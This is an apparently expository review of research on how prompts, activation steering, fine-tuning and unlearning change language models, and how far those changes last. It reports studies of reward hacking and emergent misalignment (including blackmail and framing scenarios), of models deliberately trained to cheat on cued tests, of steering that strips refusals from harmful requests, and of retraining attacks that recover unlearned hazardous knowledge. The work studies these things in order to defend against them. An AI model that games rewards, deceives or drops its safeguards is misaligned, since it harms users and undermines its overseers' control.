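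### How instructions fade over a conversation

An instruction can lose its effect even if nobody deletes it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models eventually returned to their default way of responding. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that compliance fell as conversations got longer in several model architectures.

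The usual explanation involves attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier tokens, using weights that add up to one. If all tokens had equal weights, a 50-token instruction would receive 10% of the total in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real weights are far from equal, but the instruction still shares the total with a growing amount of other text. Patel and colleagues (2026), cited in the same review, argue that attention cannot strengthen its focus on a task as interfering text builds up. On this account, a user who contradicts the instruction adds to interference already present in the conversation.

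Drift can level off over time. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from a reference model in rewriting tasks and when they played users in the τ-Bench benchmark. The divergence levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. The paper models drift as a process in which each turn adds some new drift while part of the old drift decays. In a simplified example where half of the existing drift carries over to the next turn and each turn adds 2 units, drift rises from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5, and approaches 4. If a reminder halves the amount added per turn, the limit falls to 2. A plateau may still be a poor result, since drift would also level off once a model had fully returned to its default.

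*DIAL* (2026) compared prompts with steering over ten turns. The prompt gave the model a concept to express in the first turn only, while DIAL, the paper's steering method, acted on the activations at every token. DIAL kept more of the concept than the prompt did, but it also weakened in later turns. Unfamiliarity with long conversations was probably part of the cause, because DIAL had learned only from single-turn responses and training on long contexts reduced the weakening. Distance from the original instruction cannot fully explain it, since the steering was equally close to every token. When the researchers restated the concept in every turn, combining the prompt with steering kept the most of it. Repeating a shallow intervention can therefore make it last longer.

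### Finding a direction and steering along it

The length of an answer makes a simple example of activation steering. Glass and colleagues wrote 408 requests that tend to produce long answers, such as "Explain the stock market", and ran a model on such requests with and without an added instruction to be very brief. At each layer, they took the average activations with the instruction and subtracted the average without it:

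v = mean(h with brevity instruction) − mean(h without it), d = v / ‖v‖.

The vector d points from "ordinary answer" towards "brief answer". For any new activations h, the number dᵀh measures how far h extends in that direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then dᵀh = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The projection h′ = h − d(dᵀh) subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves h′ = (3.2, −2.4). The new activations have no component along d, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Projecting out a brevity direction should make the model less sensitive to requests for short answers.

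A program can do this subtraction at run time, each time the model processes a token. Developers can get the same result by changing the weights once. Parts of each layer take some internal values z, multiply them by a matrix of weights W, and add the product Wz to the activations. If W′ = W − ddᵀW replaces W, the layer adds

W′z = Wz − d(dᵀWz),

which is the old contribution with its component along d projected out. Nobody who receives the model has to know about the steering.

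To make answers shorter, Glass and colleagues strengthened the brevity direction instead of deleting it. They used W′ = W + a·ddᵀW, where a sets the strength. With a = 0.5, the activations in the example would change from (5, 0) to (5.9, 1.2), and their component along d would grow from 3 to 4.5. A strength of 1 in every layer produced degenerate text in early trials, so the researchers used a program to search for separate strengths for each layer that shortened answers while changing the model's responses to unrelated prompts as little as possible. A simpler kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. Glass and colleagues note that this works only at run time, because a matrix cannot absorb such a constant.

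Run-time steering can work without staying on for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu steered only at the last token of the prompt, or for a short span starting there, in four models and five tasks. Steering a single token often gave much of the control that steering every token did, with less damage to the models' general abilities. It could also control the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. The effect presumably lasted because steering changed the first words of the response, which then influenced the rest.

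### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

A steering direction is an average over many prompts, so it may not fit an individual prompt. After Glass and colleagues steered five models against refusal, the models refused between 1 and 12 of 100 harmful requests, down from between 60 and 99. Penetrance was incomplete across inputs, since the requests that Qwen3-14B still refused went through the same edited weights as those it now answered.

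Strengthening a direction should also affect inputs unevenly, because the formula multiplies the existing component dᵀh by 1 + a. If an input produces no activity along the brevity direction, the edit has no effect, and if the component is negative, the edit pushes the activations further away from brevity. Glass and colleagues measured answer length only on requests that ended with an instruction to be brief. Their results therefore show that steering made the models respond more strongly to that instruction, but not that the same edit would shorten answers when nobody had asked for short ones.

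Zhu and Zhu analyse why a fixed steering vector cannot reproduce everything that a prompt does. In an attention head, the component of a layer that performs attention, every earlier token has a key, which determines its weight, and a value, which is the information it contributes. Writing a for the unnormalised weights and v for the values, the head's output is

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ.

Adding a prompt token p adds a term to both sums. To get the same output without p, steering must give an existing token n the combined weight aₙ + aₚ and the weighted average value (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ). Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, some vector added to token n achieves this exactly.

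The match can fail when the model's internal state changes. Suppose at one point in its answer the model gives token n a weight of 2 and the prompt token p a weight of 1. The steered token then needs a weight of 3 and a value made of two-thirds n and one-third p. If the weights at a later point are 2 and 4, the steered token needs a weight of 6 and a value made of one-third n and two-thirds p. Because the vector is fixed, the value keeps its old proportions and the prompt's information receives too little emphasis.

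Zhu and Zhu identify a family of internal states for which a single vector gives an exact match, and prove that outside this family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Their measurements in real models followed this pattern, and the match generally became less accurate with more prompt or steered tokens. The proof covers one attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, so it does not predict which user requests will make steering fail, but it gives a reason to expect that a vector tested on one set of inputs will be less reliable on others.

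### What further training does to steered models

Glass and colleagues wrote steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made one version of each model that refused less and another that gave shorter answers when asked to be brief. They then trained each version further in two common ways, neither of which aimed to reverse the steering.

The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers. The researchers estimated that about 0.1% of the answers, or roughly 260, were refusals. The reinforcement learning used prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection instead. A separate reward model gave harmful answers low scores, so this training also worked against the steering, but it included no written refusals for the models to copy.

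The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and the average length, in tokens, of its answers to 300 requests. P is the preservation score, the fraction of the steering effect that remained.

| Behaviour | Model | Before steering | After steering | After supervised training | P, supervised | After reinforcement learning | P, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
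| Refusal | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Refusal | Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Length | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
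| Length | Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Length | Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Length | Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| Length | SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, steering lowered the refusal rate from 0.97 to 0.08, and supervised training raised it again to 0.63. The preservation score is therefore

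P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.34 / 0.89 ≈ 0.38.

Averaged over the five models, the refusal score was 0.31 after supervised training, a loss of 69%, and 0.98 after reinforcement learning, a loss of 2%.

Supervised training raised the average refusal rate from 0.06 to 0.61 in the five steered models. The same training raised it only from 0.90 to 0.94 in unsteered copies, so it did not simply make every model refuse more. About 260 refusals among a quarter of a million examples were apparently enough to bring back much of the behaviour. Calculating a recovery ratio would require a model that had never learned to refuse, and Glass and colleagues did not train one. Still, such a quick return suggests that steering had left most of what produces refusals in place.

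The gap between 69% and 2% does not show that steering survives reinforcement learning better than it survives supervised training, because the two set-ups used different data and only the supervised data contained refusals for the models to imitate. The supervised training also ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for reinforcement learning, and used a learning rate ten times as high. Glass and colleagues propose isolating one of these differences by varying the share of refusals in the supervised data and keeping everything else the same.

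The five models' scores for answer length after supervised training averaged 0.73, but none was close to that average. The three Llama models kept the whole effect or more, Qwen3-14B lost most of it, and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B also had the lowest scores for refusal. Their low scores on both probably reflect differences between the models rather than in the steering. The researchers used a weaker, layer-by-layer version of the method to steer those two against refusal, but they used the same kind of steering on all five models for length.

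The scores above 1 are harder to interpret. Glass and colleagues report the answer lengths of unsteered copies only after reinforcement learning, which shortened them from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The steered models averaged 59.4 tokens after the same training, so most of their brevity came from the steering. There is no such comparison for supervised training, so the OpenOrca data may have shortened the Llama models' answers, or lengthened SOLAR's, regardless of the steering.

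It is also unclear how much the results vary by chance. The researchers repeated one experiment five times, using reinforcement learning to train the Qwen3-14B version that refused less. The final refusal rate stayed between 0.13 and 0.16, but this training barely changed the behaviour. Supervised training changed it a great deal, so its results could vary more between runs.

### Behaviour that returned while the edit stayed in place

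Supervised training might have restored refusals by reversing the steering, with each update putting back part of what the edit had taken out of the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d at each stage. Their recovery ratio for the edit is

ρ = (‖dᵀW after training‖ − ‖dᵀW steered‖) / (‖dᵀW original‖ − ‖dᵀW steered‖).

A value of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the weights write along d as strongly as they did originally. The average across all 20 combinations of model, behaviour and training was 0.004, so training had undone only 0.4% of the edit. Even for refusal after supervised training, where 69% of the behavioural effect had gone, the average was about 1%. The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the amount of the edit that was undone.

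Training changed the weights along the direction d almost three times as much as along a random direction, so a low ρ does not mean that training left d alone. But these changes were nearly at right angles to the original weight pattern, with an average cosine of 0.071 (1 would mean that they restored the old pattern, and 0 that they were unrelated to it). A more direct measure, the share of the edit that training had cancelled, never exceeded 0.79%. These measurements cover only the matrices that contained the edit, so they do not rule out an indirect reversal elsewhere.

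The behaviour must have returned largely through another mechanism, much as the yeast strains acquired second mutations while the deleted gene stayed missing. Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Training may have strengthened existing backup components or built new ones. The researchers did not steer the retrained models along the same direction again, which would help to show whether the restored refusals still depend on it.

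The study recommends testing a steered model's behaviour again after any further training. Where developers control how the model runs, it also recommends run-time steering over editing the weights, because they can compute a new steering direction after each round of training. This advice conflicts with the assumption that a deeper intervention always lasts longer. An edit in the weights is harder for a user to switch off, but run-time steering is easier for the developer to renew. The study does not compare steering with fine-tuning for the same behaviour, so it does not show which is more durable.

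### Prompts and steering applied during training

Some researchers use prompts and steering during training to change what a model learns, then remove them. Because their effects end up in the weights, these methods complicate a ranking of interventions from shallowest to deepest as prompts, steering and fine-tuning.

One such method, inoculation prompting, addresses a side effect of reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also behave worse in unrelated situations, for example by helping malicious users or undermining oversight. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable in this case. This likely helps because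 the prompt already gives a reason to cheat, so training does less to reinforce a general disposition towards misconduct.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about ways to cheat in the prompt. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Without inoculation, they also scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct, which included scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. With an inoculation prompt during training, models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned it. However, according to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation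 prompting in the models they tested.

Concept ablation fine-tuning applies a projection during training. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, used it while training models to write insecure code, which can also cause emergent misalignment. They first fine-tuned a model normally and looked for the main differences between its activations before and after. They read the text that most strongly activated each direction of difference and selected the directions related to illegal activity, violence or secrecy. They then restarted fine-tuning from the original model and projected these directions out at every step. The projection also blocks the part of each training update that would have passed through those directions, so the model has to learn the task without relying on them. After training, the model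 runs without the projection.

Projecting out the selected directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned than the ablated models at the same level of code insecurity, which suggests that the projection did not work merely by making the models learn less. Projecting out random directions reduced misalignment less than projecting out the selected ones.

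The researchers also tested multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue, such as the usual gender of people in a profession, predicted the right answer throughout training. When they reversed the cue in testing, ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed in a task where the model had to distinguish two kinds of grammar question, because the researchers could not find separate directions for them. They add that a model might learn to bypass an imperfect projection, or learn another bad generalisation that nobody had thought to block.

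Preventative steering adds a direction instead of ablating it. Researchers working on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. A commenter on the post by kh4dien and colleagues explains that the model then does not need to learn the trait itself, and finds it odd that adding a concept and deleting it should have similar results. Perhaps the results are similar because both methods reduce the pressure on the weights to encode the trait. Ablation stops the training signal from passing through the direction, while addition supplies what the training examples would otherwise have taught. Preventative steering thus works much like an inoculation prompt, but uses a vector instead of words.

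Since depth means how early an intervention acts, all three methods belong with fine-tuning, even though they use prompts and steering. Jose and Stastny also tried delivering the inoculating message earlier, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted the idea when questioned and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had received neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Using the inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning worked better than this earlier intervention.

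Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape what the model learned later, and the model had not previously associated reward hacking with those views. Timing alone therefore does not explain the failure. The researchers gave the documents to a finished chat model, so the experiment does not show what the documents would do if a model read them before forming the association.

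## Experiments that suppress a behaviour by fine-tuning and then train the model again

Fine-tuning is the usual way to correct a fault in a finished model, and it acts earlier in the model's development than steering or a prompt. The most detailed test of how long such a correction lasts comes from He and colleagues, who taught models to misbehave, trained the misbehaviour away with several forms of fine-tuning, and then trained the models again. Although both methods were fine-tuning, at the end of one test a model corrected by ordinary supervised fine-tuning misbehaved about nine times as often as one corrected by the researchers' own method.

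### Two models that misbehave on purpose

He and colleagues call their deliberately flawed models "model organisms". One of them misbehaves only when given a cue. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In 80% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong option. The cue could be a professor's supposed opinion, a piece of grading code, a line of metadata or a system note. In the training answers to these questions, the reasoning began normally, mentioned the cue partway through and ended on the wrong option. The other questions had no cue and kept their normal answers.

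The exploit rate measures this kind of cheating. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the planted option when the cue is there.

The other model misbehaves without any cue. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding requests answered with subtly insecure code, which causes the emergent misalignment described in the previous section. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested expired medications to a user who was bored.

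To correct the cheating model, the researchers targeted its fault directly with 1,000 new training questions that included a cue but came with sound reasoning and the right answer. They had no such target for the other model, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the methods train the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the corrective answers. Gradient ascent makes the cheating answers less likely while preserving normal answers to questions without a cue.

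Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes four answers, and a program gives a reward of 1 for the correct option and −1 for the planted one. Each answer then receives an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three answers are correct and one follows the cue, then μ = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.87, so each correct answer gets about 0.58 and the cheating answer gets −1.73. If all four are correct, there is no difference to learn from.

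During GRPO training, once a model usually behaves well from the first word, it rarely produces a partly misaligned answer, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. He et al. suspect that later training brings the behaviour back through these rarely practised cases.

The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), makes the model practise recovering after a bad answer has begun. They first sample 50 answers per question from the misbehaving model and keep the bad ones. During training, the model starts each question from an empty answer and from two of these bad answers, each cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens. In one such opening, the model might already have noticed the cue and decided to follow it. The model writes four continuations from each starting point, and the program rewards those that still reach the right option.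 Only the continuations affect the weights, so the model does not learn to write the bad openings. The program also calculates advantages separately for each starting point, which stops the easy empty starts from dominating the update.

The researchers also tried Prefix-SFT to test whether exposure to bad openings was enough. It uses the same openings but trains the model to copy a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer after each one.

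The table shows exploit rates immediately after each treatment.

| Treatment | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief supervised fine-tuning | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

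GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B because the model cheated so consistently that its answers differed little in reward. Its accuracy on questions without a cue also fell, to 25.1%. A single pass of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO fixed the cheating but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. PEARL worked without this step, and it gave GPT-OSS-20B the highest accuracy on questions with a cue, 55.4% compared with 51.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

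### How much of the cheating returned

He and colleagues then put the corrected models through their separate tests of recovery cost and persistence. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | After correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
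| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate for every method with available figures, but the rate was low to begin with. Measured by the preservation score, supervised fine-tuning kept (70.3 − 11.1) / (70.3 − 5.9) ≈ 0.92 of its effect, GRPO kept 0.91 and PEARL kept 0.97.

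Targeted training weakened the suppression much more. After 2,000 examples, more than a third of the relevant answers followed the cue again under every method except PEARL. The methods had barely differed after 500 examples, so a short relearning test would have made them look almost equally durable. Prefix-SFT did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that PEARL's advantage comes from rewarding recovery from bad openings during training, not just from including those openings in the training data.

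The ranking changed on Qwen3-4B. PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, the rate was much lower for supervised fine-tuning than for PEARL. He and colleagues attribute this to corrective data that directly targeted the cue. The size or family of the model must also matter, because GPT-OSS-20B received the same kind of data and PEARL lasted longer there.

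After training on unrelated reasoning examples, the exploit rate of the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to correct fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. This was close to the final rates for supervised fine-tuning (4.5%) and PEARL (4.0%). The reasoning examples apparently suppressed the cheating by themselves, so the low final rates on Qwen3-4B are poor evidence of how durable each correction was.

### Resistance greater than that of an untreated model

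The methods differed more clearly on the insecure-code model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code. The GRPO and PEARL versions began with brief supervised fine-tuning. The first row shows the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not previously been trained on the insecure code.

| Model | No further training | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
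|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The original model reached 13.3% misalignment after 2,000 examples. The model corrected by supervised fine-tuning needed between 12,000 and 18,000 examples to reach that level, a recovery ratio of 6 to 9. PEARL's ratio is above 9 because the misalignment had not returned by the end of the test.

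Removal should give a ratio near 1, but these models learned the behaviour far more slowly than the original model did. The corrective training probably added resistance of its own, which can hide any structure that remains. A better control would be an original model that received the same safety training but had never learned from insecure code. He and colleagues did not include one, so PEARL's result is strong evidence of durability but does not show whether the original cause of the misbehaviour is gone.

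The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The judge that scored the final answers had also supplied PEARL's rewards, so the model might have learned to produce answers that this particular judge would score well, but three other judges also gave PEARL very low misalignment rates. On 48 questions not used in training, its rate was 2.0% after 18,000 examples, compared with 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning. PEARL generates up to three times as many answers during training as GRPO, but when the researchers gave both methods 24 answers per question, PEARL still ended at 0.12% and GRPO at 1.50%. The ranking of the methods mostly held at three learning rates.

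Further training on unrelated reasoning did not bring back this kind of misalignment. For supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. The same later training had roughly doubled cheating in the same base model, so a persistence score for one behaviour can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Testing whether unlearned facts are still there

Fine-tuning created the behaviours in these experiments, or at least made them much stronger. Unlearning usually targets knowledge from pretraining, and a relearning test on knowledge has an extra difficulty because the retraining examples may simply teach the missing facts again.

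Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this. They choose facts where knowing one does not help to guess another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the remaining facts rises, the model must still have held them, because the retraining data did not contain them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%.

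Deeb and Roger initially reported that unlearning failed on all four of their datasets. After retraining, no method came close to halving the model's accuracy on the facts that the retraining left out. One dataset consisted of random names and birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The other three covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of historical events, general academic questions and hazardous science.

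A reviewer's comment then led them to a mistake in the birthday dataset, where some names appeared twice with different dates. After they corrected it and repeated the experiment, retraining no longer brought the birthdays back, so unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights. The results for the three kinds of pretrained knowledge stayed the same.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the birthdays by changing one set of layers and tried to unlearn them by changing different layers. Retraining recovered the birthdays, so the test could detect hidden ones. It is therefore unlikely that retraining failed to recover the birthdays in the corrected experiment because the test cannot generally detect facts taught by fine-tuning.

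Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove than the birthdays because the model learned it earlier, or because it is a different kind of knowledge. The birthdays were random, so the model had to memorise each one separately, whereas real facts have many connections to other things it knows. Isolated facts may be easier to erase. However, the exact year of an event also seems fairly isolated, and the model recovered the years. Mixing invented birthdays into a pretraining corpus and then unlearning them would help distinguish between the two explanations.

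Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also test invented facts in *Spectral Unlearning*, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors whose details a model learns by fine-tuning. They made a model unlearn 10% of the dataset, retrained it on a tenth of that portion, and measured how easily it could complete an answer from a short opening. With one version of their method, the model stayed close to a control that had never been trained on the forgotten data throughout the retraining.

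The method changes how an unlearning update moves the weights. Standard optimisers scale each weight separately. Spectral unlearning treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole and splits it into directions with different strengths:

G = UΣVᵀ.

Ideally, the update leaves out Σ, which holds the strengths, and uses only UVᵀ, so that every direction present in the gradient receives a step of the same size. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. Choi and colleagues tested three unlearning objectives, and with all three, the spectral update left less of the forgotten text extractable after relearning than a standard optimiser did.

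### Knowledge that returned after 200 steps

Results for pretrained knowledge are less encouraging. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the K-FADE method and tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that might help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

K-FADE looks for the change to the weights that most reduces the unwanted outputs while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. Its basic step is

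Δθ ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the direction in weight space that most increases the model's error on the unwanted text, G (here a different matrix from the one above) measures how sensitive the model's other outputs are to each change, and λ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that g pushes two weights equally, but the outputs to be kept are four times as sensitive to the first weight. Ignoring λ, the method moves the first weight only a quarter as far as the second.

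K-FADE reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Two older methods, RMU and ELM, reduced it to about the same level. McKinney and colleagues then trained the models for 200 steps of eight texts each. Training on a small part of the forgotten material, or on harmless biology papers, restored nearly all of the lost performance whichever method they had used.

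For the two older methods, even training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, restored the original scores. Those 1,600 general passages are very unlikely to have taught the model its specialised biology again, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning, and ordinary training made it accessible. K-FADE resisted Wikitext best, but the test was easy in one respect because the method had used Wikitext to decide which outputs to preserve.

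A developer who keeps control of the weights can also reapply the unlearning. K-FADE's update is the difference in weights between the unlearned model and the original. McKinney and colleagues found that adding this difference to a retrained model lowered its biology score again, even when the model had been retrained on the forgotten material itself. As with steering, a correction can be easy to undo but also easy to reapply, though the developer can't reapply it to a copy that someone else controls.

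### Why relearning is fast, and newer methods that slow it down

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for these rapid returns. They split a model's activations on the target text into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent and other common methods mainly changed these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. The many minor components changed less during unlearning, but those changes were harder to reverse.

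Using a simplified, linear model of training, they estimate the share of the change to component k that retraining reverses as

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cT = 1, retraining reverses 98% of the change to a component with a variance of 4, but only about 10% of the change to one with a variance of 0.1.

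Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that more of the change goes into the minor ones. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on Deeb and Roger's test for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the accuracy regained divided by the accuracy lost.

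| Knowledge | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
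| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Years of events | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Years of events | MLP Breaking + CIR | 68.4% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 19% |
| Years of events | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

Removing the cybersecurity material with the combined method did little harm to general knowledge, lowering accuracy on a broad academic test from 65.1% to 64.7%. But much of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR reduced accuracy after cybersecurity retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

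These results weaken the idea that pretrained knowledge always comes back, but they do not establish that it was removed. The formula above implies that changes to minor components return slowly, so an attacker who retrains for longer might recover more. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would have difficulty recovering these changes, because the signals along minor components tend to cancel out across examples. Testing this claim would require much longer attacks. Deeb and Roger's test also assumes that fine-tuning can bring out any knowledge left in the model, so a method that makes a model hard to fine-tune could pass the test without removing the facts.

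### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji and colleagues (2025) have proposed that fine-tuning is fragile because of a general property they call elasticity, a model's tendency to return under further training to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Ji and colleagues found that additional fine-tuning quickly erased behaviours from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours from pretraining were far more robust.

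In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A large dataset has more influence than a small one on how training uses the model's limited capacity. They deduce that new training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. SmolLM3 had about 300 times as much text in pretraining and midtraining as in post-training, so by this rule further training would erode what it learned in post-training about 300 times as fast as what it learned earlier.

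Several of the results above fit this. Unlearning is a small amount of late training, and further training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo RMU's unlearning. Facts taught by fine-tuning were easier to erase than facts from pretraining. He and colleagues applied supervised correction to GPT-OSS-20B, then gave it unrelated training. After the unrelated training, cheating rose from 5.9% towards the original model's 26.1%, and misalignment fell from 3.6% to below the original model's 1.5%.

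The steering experiments fit elasticity less well. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in post-training, so a model that drifts towards its pretrained state should not start refusing again. Yet refusals returned in the models that Glass and colleagues had steered. The few refusals in the later training data probably caused part of this. Still, a model may return to its state just before the latest intervention, whichever training stage produced that state. Elasticity also doesn't account for which components an update changes, and the MCU results suggest that this can greatly affect how much comes back.

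Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested a related idea, that the effects of training on documents last longer than those of training on questions and answers because documents resemble pretraining data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to show compassion for animals, using one format or the other, and scored it on 26 questions.

| Training format | Before further training | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 unrelated examples |
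|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model started with a large advantage, which almost disappeared after 5,000 examples of further training. This is consistent with elasticity, which depends on the amount of data rather than its format. But the document-trained model had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the effect of its training should have lasted longer. The question-and-answer model's score also rose by 11 points with no further training on animals, so the benchmark must partly measure a general ability to answer questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that another team found lasting effects when it gave similar documents to a model before instruction training.

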